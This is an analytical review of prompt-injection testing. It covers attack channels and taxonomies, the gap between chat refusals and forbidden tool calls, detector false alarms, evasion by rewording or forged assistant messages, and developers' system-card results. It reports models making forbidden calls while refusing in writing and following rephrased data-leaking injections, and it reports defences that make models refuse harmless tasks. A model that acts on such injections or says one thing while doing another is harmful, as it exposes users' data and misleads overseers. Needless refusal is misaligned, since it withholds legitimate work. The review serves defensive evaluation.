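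A test built from attacks on weak models will make a strong model look safer than it is. The competition's benchmark, which some developers now use in their own reports, has this problem to some extent. It includes 344 attacks that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. Opus failed on 2.5% of the whole set, and about a third of those failures were probably on attacks that had already worked on it.

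The publicly available attacks are even less suitable for testing closed models. These 95 attacks worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models in the competition. A low score on them is very weak evidence that a closed model is robust, because similar models had already resisted them all.

Someone testing a strong model should therefore start with attacks that beat other strong models, then have people develop new ones against the model itself. Reporting the success rate separately for each source of attacks would show whether a low average comes from robustness or from many weak attacks.

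### Familiar wording in new channels

In their taxonomy, PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis sort attacks only by how the attacker builds the text, and record the channel separately. A false claim of authority, for example, counts as the same construction in an email, a web page or a tool description. They describe poisoned tool descriptions, poisoned memories and messages between agents as new channels that carry familiar constructions.

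PIAtlas has six classes, each based on a part of the text that an attacker can change without changing the request:

- the instruction itself
- its apparent source
- how readable the text is to a filter
- the reason given for complying
- the situation or role the model is told to adopt
- the form of the response

Damianakis and Psounis compared these six classes with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found that every category fit without adding a seventh class. They also examined 13 publicly disclosed attacks, and none used more than three classes.

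They have a good argument against treating every new channel as a new kind of attack. They found that widely used agent benchmarks, including AgentDojo, covered only two to four of the six classes. Adding ten channels to such a benchmark would still leave out the same kinds of attack wording. In LLMail-Inject, a competition to attack an email assistant with live defences, 69% of a sample of attacks disguised the text, compared with 5% in the curated benchmarks. The sample covers attempts whether or not they succeeded, and all of them came through email, so the difference could reflect the channel as well as the defences.

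The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed offers some support. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation, appeared in 63 nearly identical successful attacks across 21 scenarios. No setting had more than 18 scenarios, so the template must have worked in at least two settings.

But a familiar construction can still work much better in one channel than in another. In *MCPTox*, payloads written for tool descriptions often worked there, but payloads written for tool outputs almost never did. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that the key trick in many of the disclosed attacks was how the text reached the model. PIAtlas classifies how attacks are built, so it doesn't predict how often they succeed.

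Ying and colleagues count hidden Unicode as a channel, and it produced their largest difference between modes. PIAtlas classifies invisible characters that reach the model as a method, because they disguise text. Researchers could therefore report the same 116 successes as evidence of either a dangerous channel or a dangerous method. They would have to agree on definitions before they could measure an interaction between channel and method.

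### What a full grid would need

A grid tests wording and channel together, but it requires classifying them separately. It is still unclear how much the combination of method and channel matters. Researchers could measure this with the kind of regression that Sakib and colleagues used, with methods in place of models. If the term for the combination added little and the best method was the same in every channel, a tester could safely choose the method and the channel separately. Otherwise, the tester would have to try the combinations. Sakib and colleagues' controlled study couldn't answer this because it varied the wording in only one of its two channels.

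To separate the effect of the channel from that of the attack method, researchers would need to test every method in every channel, with the same user tasks and attacker goals. Where a combination is impossible, they should leave that cell of the grid empty and compare channels only on methods that can be used in all of them. They would also need to set the same step limit for every run and test several models, since the riskiest channel differs between models. They should record whether each payload reached the model, so that they don't count an attack that never arrived as one the model resisted.

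By a standard calculation, each cell of the grid would need about 140 runs to tell a 5% success rate from a 15% one, assuming an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A grid of 13 methods and 16 channels would therefore need about 29,000 runs for one model in one mode, four times as many as Ying and colleagues used.

Fixed wording would still favour some channels, because attackers wrote it with particular channels in mind. A second round of tests could give attackers equal time to adapt each method to each channel. If the same methods then worked best in every channel, that would strongly support Damianakis and Psounis's view and suggest that most of the differences between channels in earlier tests came from badly fitted payloads.

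## Defences that hold only where they were tested

Defences can depend on the channel as much as attacks do. For example, repeating the user's request reduced attacks through tool outputs but not through tool descriptions. Filters that stopped almost every attack in tool outputs let many more through in answers to an agent's questions. Refusal training, injection detectors and strict system prompts have similar gaps that the usual tests often miss.

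### Refusing in chat but making the tool call

Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests mainly through examples of written conversation. An agent with tools also receives requests through the user's message, but it can do harm by acting as well as by replying, so a refusal has to prevent the action as well as the answer.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. They wrote each request in three versions: plain chat, chat with tools available, and chat with tools and jailbreak-style pressure. A program checked the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data. In the table, the "gap" is the share of harmful requests refused in chat that led to a forbidden call when the model had tools.

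| Model | Refused in chat | Forbidden call with tools | Gap | Gap under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% | 65.7% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% | 34.7% |

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-14B refused almost the same share of harmful requests in chat, but Qwen's gap was more than twice as large. Five of the 10 pairs of models changed order when ranked by forbidden calls instead of chat refusals. We would expect this if the two rankings were unrelated, but five models are too few to say much about models in general.

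Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It looks safest with tools because it rarely used them. Across the five models, 73% to 100% of the calls made in response to harmful requests were unsafe, so the differences between models partly reflect how readily they use tools. The versions with tools also named particular tools, so some of the gap may come from that change in wording.

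A model can refuse a request in writing and still act on it in the same response. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven open models a tool that fetches a web page, then asked them to use a particular page for a harmful purpose. The models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of the calls they made. Fetching a page does little harm in itself, but on average 74.5% of all calls led to a harmful answer once the model had received the page.

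*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found the same behaviour in six leading models. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused in writing (79.3%), compared with 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some of these runs, the model may have been looking something up before deciding to refuse. But even when the system prompt told the six models to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool, there were 219 cases in which a model refused in writing and still made a forbidden call.

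Claude's advantage came mostly from not calling tools. With a neutral system prompt, it made no tool call in 74% of runs. In runs with a tool call, all six models made forbidden calls at similar rates, between 76% and 89%.

Testing only tool calls can mislead in the opposite direction. In the study by Nawal and colleagues, Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models. But it often gave a harmful answer without fetching the page, and its overall rate of harmful answers was 67.2%, the third highest.

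### The refusal signal inside the model

Gupta and colleagues also looked for the cause of the gap inside the models. Just before a model starts its answer, its internal state is a long list of numbers, $x$. They averaged these states over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then scaled the difference between the averages to length 1. This gives a direction $r$, and the strength of the refusal signal for any request is

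$$s=r\cdot x.$$

In four of the five models, all but Llama-3.1-70B, the signal on harmful requests was weaker when tools were available than when the model could only chat. In all five, a weak signal helped predict an unsafe call. Between 76% and 86% of the time, a prompt that led to an unsafe call had a weaker signal than one that did not.

A weak signal might accompany unsafe calls without causing them, so the researchers restored it to its strength in chat and left the rest of the internal state alone:

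$$x' = x+(s_{\text{chat}}-s_{\text{tools}})\,r.$$

Restoring the signal reversed 13% of unsafe calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen and 34% in Command R. It reversed 90% in Gemma, but Gemma had made few unsafe calls. In most reversals, the model made no call at all. At least 80% of the calls that the models still made were unsafe, so restoring the signal made models less likely to act but did little to make their actions safer.

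The signal is also an imperfect measure of refusal. Removing it entirely made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often in chat, though removing a true refusal signal should have made them refuse less.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, suggest a reason restoring the signal achieves so little. They moved the same harmful tasks from chat to tool use in steps, using eight open models. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of the tasks in chat and 96% with agent-style instructions but no tools. It refused 55% when shown the tools but told to answer in prose, and 10% when told to act. Across the eight models, the refusal rate fell by a total of 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points, and just showing them the tools caused roughly a quarter to three-fifths of the fall.

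A direction that separated harmful from harmless requests in chat also separated them fairly well when tools were present, so the models could still recognise harm. In chat, though, they tended to refuse even requests with a weak harm signal, while with tools they refused mainly when the signal was strong.

The two teams calculated their signals in much the same way, so their results can be combined. Suppose a model refuses whenever $s$ is above a threshold, and that the threshold is higher with tools:

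$$\tau_{\text{tools}}>\tau_{\text{chat}}.$$

Restoring $s$ to its chat level would then prevent an unsafe call only if $s_{\text{chat}}$ was above $\tau_{\text{tools}}$. For many requests, $s_{\text{chat}}$ would fall between the two thresholds, high enough for a refusal in chat but too low for one with tools.

Llama-3.1-70B, which appears in both studies, fits this explanation well. Gupta and colleagues found no weakening of its signal, but Rodríguez and colleagues found that its refusals fell by 28 points. The explanation is still tentative, because real refusals do not depend on a single number, and because Rodríguez and colleagues used a language model to judge chat answers but a program to check tool calls.

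### Models in which text training carried over

Training on written refusals can make tool use safer in some models. Nawal and colleagues trained each of seven models on 80 harmful requests answered with refusals and 80 harmless requests answered normally. The training examples contained no tool calls, and the later test covered none of the same harmful behaviours.

Before training, the three models called the tool for between 70% and 90% of harmful requests. Training reduced that rate by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo, 54.8 in Hermes-3 and 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B, so even the best of them would still call it for more than a quarter of harmful requests. All three still used the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests.

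The other four models gave no clean result. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool for harmless requests, Qwen2.5-7B produced repeated fragments of tool calls, and Llama-3.2-3B's use of the tool for harmless requests fell to 80.7%. A test that counted only harmful calls might have scored some of these failures as successes. The researchers trained each model only once, with a single recipe, so another attempt might give different results.

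A developer therefore can't assume that text training will or won't carry over to tool calls. They have to test the model with its tools, on both harmless and harmful tasks.

### Detectors that recognise familiar attacks

A detector is a separate program, often a small language model, that checks text before the main model reads it and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Researchers commonly score detectors with a measure called F1. If $P$ is the share of flagged texts that really are attacks and $R$ is the share of attacks that the detector flags, then

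$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

An F1 score near 1 means a detector missed few attacks and raised few false alarms in the test, but the detector may do much worse on other kinds of text. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that a detector with an F1 above 0.98 flagged about a third of a set of harmless texts on security topics, taken from public sources. They chose these texts to be difficult, so a company should not expect that rate in ordinary traffic.

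Shire and Kim tried every threshold on three detectors they had trained, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of harmless texts that resembled attacks. Training on such texts nearly eliminated false alarms on similar texts the researchers had put together, but most false alarms on public texts of this kind remained. One detector caught nearly every attack in other settings but only 43.5% of those in text about code.

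The way researchers build datasets can encourage defences that work only where they were tested. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) combines 18 public datasets and merges two of them for its main test, leaving 17. Six of these contain only attacks, and five contain only harmless text. A detector trained on such a collection can score well by recognising which dataset a text comes from. Testing the detector on a whole dataset left out of training is a better check, because it cannot have learned that dataset's style.

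*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested detectors on the text that tools return to an agent in AgentDojo, and found false alarms on about a fifth of the harmless outputs. One detector, PIGuard, gave its highest score to a message confirming a password change. Yet PIGuard caught nearly every injection in BIPIA, an older benchmark with email and table tasks, on which an earlier comparison had judged it effective.

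A false-alarm rate of one in five would make most agents unusable. If an agent reads ten tool outputs during a task and each has a 20% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 89\%.$$

At a 1% false-alarm rate it would be about 10%. The real figure depends on whether false alarms cluster in particular tools, but the calculation shows why a detector that works for single emails may not suit an agent.

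Detectors also miss more attacks when the wording is unfamiliar. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, ran the open-source tool prompt-shield on 8,276 attacks from three benchmarks. The tool caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to abandon its instructions, but about 37% of subtle indirect ones, in which the planted instruction looked like an ordinary request. The detection rate for subtle attacks ranged from 11.7% to 75.4%, depending on the test.

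These figures come from a version of the tool that only matched text against a fixed list of patterns, so it unsurprisingly missed attacks not on the list. Munirathinam, who develops the tool, had switched off its more advanced detectors, so the 37% does not show the limit of detectors that learn from examples. Rewording an attack can weaken other kinds of detector too. In one group of attacks in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), rewriting the planted text to avoid detection lowered the detection rate from 98.9% to 74.3%.

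Some products flag harmless prompts more often when they contain words common in attacks. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 113 such prompts in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*. LakeraGuard flagged 58.5% of them, compared with 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts. ProtectAI's detector flagged 53.9%, compared with 13.8%.

The suspicious words explain only part of these increases, because the two sets of prompts also differed in other ways. When Li and colleagues removed those words from the same 113 prompts, ProtectAI's rate fell by 30 points but LakeraGuard's by only 11.

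### Models trained to distrust the end of a prompt

Developers can train the model itself to ignore planted instructions, rather than add a detector. Two such methods, StruQ and SecAlign, train it on examples that contain attacks. In such training data, the attack often comes after the legitimate text, so the model may learn to distrust whatever comes last.

Li and colleagues tested this by putting two harmless exam questions in one prompt. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, Llama-3 trained with StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Without StruQ, Llama-3 refused 4% of the second questions. Mistral trained with SecAlign refused 1.1% of the first questions and 89.6% of the second. The effect was smaller for some other combinations, such as Llama-3 with SecAlign, which refused 34% of the second questions.

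The model would be right to decline the second task if an attacker had planted it, but nobody had in these tests. A model that uses position to guess who wrote an instruction will sometimes refuse its own user. It might also trust an attack that appears early in its input, such as one in a tool description, although Li and colleagues did not test this.

They also report that adding a single suspicious word raised false refusals by 40 to 50 points in both fine-tuned models and detectors, but their table shows increases that large only for LakeraGuard and ProtectAI's detector. The defence raised the fine-tuned models' refusals of prompts with suspicious words by at most 12.4 points. The evidence that these models rely on position is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they rely on particular words.

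### Strict system prompts and exposed tools

Adding stricter rules to the system prompt is one of the easiest defences. Kaya and colleagues varied the role that carried an attack and also compared three system prompts for a shop's chatbot, based on prompts found on real websites. The basic prompt set few limits. The hardened one told the model not to reveal its data or do unrelated work, and the third also banned coding. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, averaged over 11 models with ten runs each.

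| Attacker's aim | Role carrying the attack | Basic prompt | Hardened prompt | Hardened, coding banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | User | 28% | 0% | 1% |
| Reveal the system prompt | Assistant (forged) | 41% | 38% | 42% |
| Make the chatbot write code | User | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Make the chatbot write code | Assistant (forged) | 59% | 38% | 15% |
| Send a malicious link with a tool | User | 37% | 38% | 37% |
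| Send a malicious link with a tool | Assistant (forged) | 48% | 67% | 71% |

The hardened prompt worked against attempts to extract the system prompt through ordinary user messages. But it gave almost no protection when the attacker forged an earlier message from the chatbot, and it did not stop attackers from misusing the notification tool in either role. A developer who tested only extraction through user messages would miss both failures.

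The averages obscure how much the models differed on tool misuse through user messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku and the three Gemini models failed in all ten runs under each of the three prompts, while the other seven models almost never failed. The hardened prompts therefore did not help the four models that needed protection.

The likely reason is that the stricter rules did not mention the tool. Sending notifications was part of the chatbot's job, so a ban on unrelated work did not clearly cover it. Kaya and colleagues conclude that protecting the system prompt and protecting tool instructions are largely separate problems. They built a prototype that rewrites the tool's instructions to make them harder to override.

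Explicit rules about tools can help. Cartagena and Teixeira added an instruction to check that each tool call was authorised, and the share of runs without a forbidden call rose from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 80% to 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In their tests, users asked for forbidden data, so the instruction might work less well against an attacker who forges messages. But the two results together suggest that a strict prompt mainly protects what it mentions.

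### Why fixed attacks overstate security

Researchers often test a defence by running it against a list of published attacks. If fewer attacks succeed, the defence may have made the system harder to attack in general, or it may only have learned to recognise the attacks on the list, and the test can't show which. The second explanation is more likely if the developers used similar attacks to build the defence.

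An adaptive test, in which the attacker responds to the defence, can show whether a defence holds beyond the attacks it was first tested on. Munirathinam tried this on a small scale with a prompt-shield detector that compares text with known attacks and their synonyms. The detector caught 19 of 20 ordinary attacks. When Munirathinam rewrote them to keep their meaning but use words missing from the detector's list, it caught none.

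Rewording can have a similar effect on a model with no detector. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), a model ignored ten types of obvious injection every time. When the researchers rephrased the same request to leak data to read as part of the task, the model followed it about half the time on average, and every time for some wordings. Testing only the obvious versions would have given an attack success rate of zero.

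Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences, most of which had looked almost perfect in their original tests. The defences included special prompts, additional training and detectors. This variety suggests that the weakness lay largely in how researchers had tested the defences, rather than in any one kind of defence.

A report of a low success rate should therefore say how much effort, skill and knowledge of the defence went into the attacks.

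Adaptive tests may exaggerate everyday risk. Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with plenty of computing power, and some of their attacks used a detector's confidence scores, which a real attacker might not see. They also warn that their results can't be used to rank the defences fairly, because the test conditions varied.

Fixed attacks are still useful for checking that a software update has not reopened an old weakness, because they are easy to run and repeat. They can also show how well a system resists people who copy attacks from the internet, but they provide little evidence of how well it resists someone who has studied the defence.

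### What a narrow defence can contribute

A defence can be worth using even if it doesn't stop every attack. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. A filter that catches well-known injections in email may be a sensible purchase, provided the seller describes it that way and doesn't claim that it protects against prompt injection in general. The customer then knows that tool descriptions and other channels need separate protection.

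How much a second layer adds depends on whether it fails on the same attacks as the first. For two detectors A and B,

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{A misses})\cdot P(\text{B misses}\mid\text{A misses}).$$

Suppose two detectors, A and B, each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of attacks will get past both. But if they were trained on the same examples and B misses 80% of the attacks that get past A, 8% will get past both, and B adds very little. This may be one reason Nasr and colleagues found that stacking more detectors did not solve the problem.

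Different kinds of detector can compensate better for each other's failures. Munirathinam defeated another prompt-shield detector with 20 short attacks, because that detector ignores texts below a minimum length. The full set of detectors caught all 20, and still caught 14 without its learned classifier. However, Munirathinam designed these attacks to beat only one detector, and an attacker who knew about the full set would have tried to beat every detector in it.

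An attack that evades a detector may still fail for other reasons. In the group of attacks from *Beyond Instruction Override* where rewording lowered detection to 74.3%, the attack success rate rose only from 1.7% to 2.4%. The detection rate alone would greatly overstate the harm from rewording.

The most dependable defences may be those that limit what an agent can do, because they don't have to recognise an attack by its wording. *The Framing Gap* found that two such limits held up against its data-leaking attacks, while a published defence based on fine-tuning did not. One was a list of approved destinations, which stops the agent from sending data anywhere else. The other split the work between a part that reads outside text and a part that plans actions, so the part exposed to the attack could not carry it out.

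Limits of this kind can also reduce harm when a model fails to refuse. When Cartagena and Teixeira had software block forbidden tool calls and remove personal data from tool outputs, models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. But the share of runs in which a forbidden call put personal information in the answer fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model.

These limits also protect against only some kinds of attack. A list of approved destinations would not stop an attacker who wants an email assistant to mark a message as read so that its user misses a deadline, because no data leaves the system. The defender would need another safeguard against this attack, such as requiring the user's approval before the assistant changes any message, and would have to test it in every channel that could carry the instruction.

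## What AI developers report for each channel

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes how the company tested the model and what it found. For a newly released model, the card is often the most detailed safety evidence available.

Anthropic's system cards give separate prompt-injection results for agents that write code, operate a computer through its graphical interface, browse the web, or call tools such as email. Anthropic calls these "surfaces", and one surface can combine several channels. In the browser tests, for example, the attack may reach the model as page text or in a screenshot.

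The attacks on coding and computer use come from Shade, an automated tool made by the security company Gray Swan. Shade searches for attacks that work and learns from the results. Gray Swan also ran the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed.

### Claude Opus 4.6 in coding and computer use

Anthropic's February 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 shows a large gap between settings. The figures below are for the model with extended thinking, in which it reasons at length before acting, and without extra safeguards.

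| Setting | Attempts per scenario | ASR per attempt | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Browser | 10 | 0.29% | 2.06% |
| Computer use | 200 | 17.8% | 78.6% |

The gap between Opus 4.6's attack success rates of 0% in coding and 78.6% in computer use can't show how much weaker the model was in computer use, because the two attackers were not equally strong. Gray Swan had built a stronger attacker for computer use because the previous model, Opus 4.5, had an attack success rate of 0% on the older test with extended thinking. Against the older attacker, Opus 4.6 also had a rate of 0% with extended thinking; without it, the attacker succeeded in 7.14% of scenarios within 200 attempts. Gray Swan trained a stronger coding attacker only later, after Shade had stopped finding successful attacks on Anthropic's latest models.

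Anthropic also expects lower rates in real use, because the computer-use scenarios were simple and the model could always find the planted instruction.

The effect of extended thinking also varied by setting. It made Opus 4.6 slightly safer in computer use and browsing, but on an older Gray Swan benchmark of tool use, the chance of a successful attack within 100 attempts was 21.7% with extended thinking and 14.8% without. Anthropic could not investigate why because it had no access to the benchmark's test scenarios. There were only 19, so the difference may be partly chance.

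### Claude Opus 4.8 with and without safeguards

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) shows that safeguards can change which setting is weakest. The main safeguards are probes, small detectors that look for signs of an injection in the model's internal activity. All figures in this table are from runs with thinking on.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | ASR per attempt, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | ASR per attempt, safeguards | Scenarios broken, safeguards |
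|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 10 | 31.5% | 62.8% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14% | 50.0% | 5.11% | 57.1% |
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% | 57.5% | 2.09% | 37.5% |

Of the three settings, the browser had the highest attack success rate per attempt without safeguards and the lowest with them. The safeguards cut successful attempts by 98% in the browser, 70% in coding and 28% in computer use. In computer use, the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from seven to eight out of 14, because one attempt succeeded with safeguards in a scenario where all 200 had failed without them. Anthropic reasonably treats this increase as noise.

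The reversal depends on the thinking setting. With thinking off and no safeguards, attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate in the browser (17.8%) and in coding (17.44%). Safeguards reduced the rate to 0.0% in the browser and 4.11% in coding.

The results also depend on the attacks. Professional red-teamers had developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them on Opus 4.8. The coding attacker had trained on older Claude models, using the same 40 scenarios as the final test. The browser result shows that the safeguards stop nearly all of a strong set of existing attacks. An attacker who could practise against the safeguards might succeed more often, as Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks did.

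Anthropic states in its summary that safeguards close the gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7 in practice. The detailed results support this only for the browser, where 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 4.2% against Opus 4.7, with thinking and safeguards on. In coding, attacks succeeded 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.43% against Opus 4.7. In computer use the rates were 5.11% and 0.61%, so a customer whose agents operate a desktop would have been safer with the older model. Anthropic acknowledges a slight decline in coding and argues that Opus 4.8 better balances resisting attacks with avoiding false alarms.

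Results for misuse, where the user makes the harmful request, also moved in opposite directions. Opus 4.8 refused 95.08% of malicious requests in Anthropic's coding tool, up from 91.15% for Opus 4.7, but only 81.70% of malicious computer-use tasks, down from 89.29%. Both sets of requests came through the same channel, the user, so the difference lay in the tasks and tools. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was more willing to start a computer-use task without examining its purpose.

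### Claude Opus 5 and the choice of unit

Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 in all three settings. These figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, and were again measured with thinking on.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | ASR per attempt, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | ASR per attempt, safeguards | Scenarios broken, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
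| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0.0% | 0 of 129 |
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |

Without safeguards, the browser had the highest attack success rate per attempt, but coding had the highest share of scenarios with at least one successful attack (32.5%, compared with 8.5% in the browser). Neither ranking is reliable, because the attacker had 20 times as many attempts at each coding scenario, which raises the scenario rate, and the browser and coding attacks came from different sources.

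The safeguards also differ between channels. Probes were the only safeguard in coding and computer use. In the browser, Anthropic tested "auto mode", which combines probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both.

Two other models in the same tests ranked differently in browser use and computer use. Without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time on Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% on Claude Sonnet 5. In computer use, Mythos 5 was safer, with attacks succeeding 0.82% of the time, compared with 2.25% on Sonnet 5. With auto mode on, no browser attack worked on either model, so the thirtyfold difference in this browser test would affect a customer who built an unprotected browser agent but not one who used auto mode.

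### What zero out of 129 can exclude

A result of 0 out of 129 does not mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose that a share $p$ of all scenarios of this kind would break within ten attempts. The chance that a random sample of 129 contains none of them is $(1-p)^{129}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/129}\approx 2.3\%.$$

At 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out a true scenario rate above about 2.3%, but up to around 23 in every 1,000 scenarios could still break.

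Counting all 1,290 attempts would give a limit of about 0.23%, but ten attempts at the same scenario aren't independent.

The limit also applies only to scenarios and attacks like those in the test, so no sample size would make it cover a new kind of attack written to target auto mode. Anthropic curated the scenarios and made sure the model always saw the attack, which makes the test more demanding than ordinary browsing.

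Smaller tests leave a much wider range of true rates possible. In computer use, attacks broke Opus 5 in one of 14 scenarios, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 30%.

### Which customers get the safeguards

Anthropic builds the safeguards into its products, so whether customers get them depends on how they use the model. In May, Anthropic reported that most of its agentic products used probes by default. The Opus 5 results cover Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that can control a browser. According to Anthropic, Cowork always runs probes, so no Cowork user has the configuration without probes that produced the 3.70% rate.

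Auto mode is optional in some products, although by September it was the default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic's browser results for Opus 5 cover the model with no safeguards and with auto mode, but not with probes alone. The card therefore gives no figure for the protection a Cowork user has when auto mode is left off.

A company that builds its own agent on one of these models may not have either safeguard, so the figures without safeguards are the safer ones to use until it confirms what protection it gets.

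### The same models against a stronger attacker

In July, 0.56% of coding attacks on Opus 5 succeeded. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported success rates against Opus 5 of 2.68% for the older attacker and 90.93% for a new one. Each attacker had 200 attempts at each of the same 40 scenarios.

| Model, thinking on | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
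|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |

Opus 5 was the second-safest model against the older attacker and the least safe against the stronger one. With probes on, Fable 5.1 replaced Sonnet 5 as the safest. Safety rankings can therefore change even within one setting, depending on the attacker and whether probes are on. Probes helped Opus 5 far more than Sonnet 5, so a buyer can't estimate the benefit for one model from another's results.

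Anthropic describes the stronger attacker as a stress test because the attacker trained on the same scenarios it later attacked. A real attacker would rarely know the target's set-up so well or have 200 attempts without anyone noticing. The 90.93% is therefore a poor estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice, but it shows that the earlier 0.56% was far from an upper limit.

The September card also corrected an error by Gray Swan, which had labelled some runs of the Claude 5 models "without thinking" when thinking was on. In the corrected computer-use test, attacks on Opus 5 without thinking succeeded 3.57% of the time, compared with 0.39% in the July card. The error had made it seem that thinking made little difference to Opus 5 in computer use.

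### A safeguard against misuse that weakened coding

The rise from 0.56% to 2.68% had a different cause. Anthropic's newer models have classifiers that block some requests related to cyberattacks or biology. When a classifier blocks a request, the product can pass it to an older model. For cyber requests, that model is Opus 4.8, which is more vulnerable to prompt injection. The September tests were the first to include this fallback.

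Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5 in the older coding test and 95% of those sent to Fable 5.1. Sonnet 5 never fell back, and its score was almost the same as in July, which suggests that the attacker had not changed.

Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that Fable 5.1 passed to Opus 4.8, and on none of the 369 that it answered itself. Those 369 are weak evidence about Fable 5.1's own robustness, because the classifier chose which requests Fable 5.1 answered and probably sent the attacks that looked most like hacking to Opus 4.8. But customers use the whole system, and the fallback made coding its weakest setting. Without probes, attacks succeeded 9.26% of the time in coding, 2.64% in the browser and 0.07% in computer use.

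The fallback to Opus 4.8 also caused most of the browser failures. Opus 4.8 answered only 11% of the 1,100 browser attack attempts on Fable 5.1, but those included 20 of the 29 that succeeded. Attacks succeeded about 17% of the time when Opus 4.8 answered and about 0.9% of the time when Fable 5.1 did. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded in any of the 110 scenarios.

This classifier is meant to stop users from misusing the model for hacking. It passed requests to an older model, which exposed honest users to more prompt injections. A test of either risk alone would have missed this trade-off. Anthropic says it is working to improve how its classifiers interact.

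### Gray Swan's benchmark and OpenAI's own scores

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark is the closest thing to a common test across developers. The version in the Opus 5 card had 28 scenarios covering coding, computer use and tool use, with 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models in Gray Swan's competitions. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

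| Model | ASR within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Attackers with a single attempt succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time, more often than attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5. The Claude models had no extra safeguards in this test, but Anthropic notes that other developers' public services may include some. If they do, the comparison understates Claude's lead.

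By September, Gray Swan had expanded the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and Opus 5's rate had risen to 4.8%. The new test also included the fallback to older models, so the rise may not come from the new attacks alone. Fable 5.1 had the lowest overall rate, 1.0%, but its rate was 4.1% in computer use, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. Anthropic doesn't break down its competitors' rates by setting, so a buyer can't tell whether their models are also weakest in computer use.

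Models that competitors attacked directly tend to do worse on the benchmark, so Anthropic left them out of the comparison in September. That makes the comparison fairer, but an older model can then be missing from the published results because people tested it thoroughly.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 instead gives a prompt injection score of 0.963 for known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. If this is the share of attacks that the model resisted, 3.7% succeeded. That could be consistent with the 20.8% success rate within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, since GPT-5.6 Sol has a similar 15-attempt rate and a single-attempt rate of 3.1%. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports direct attacks and attacks through tools separately, which is more useful than one combined score.

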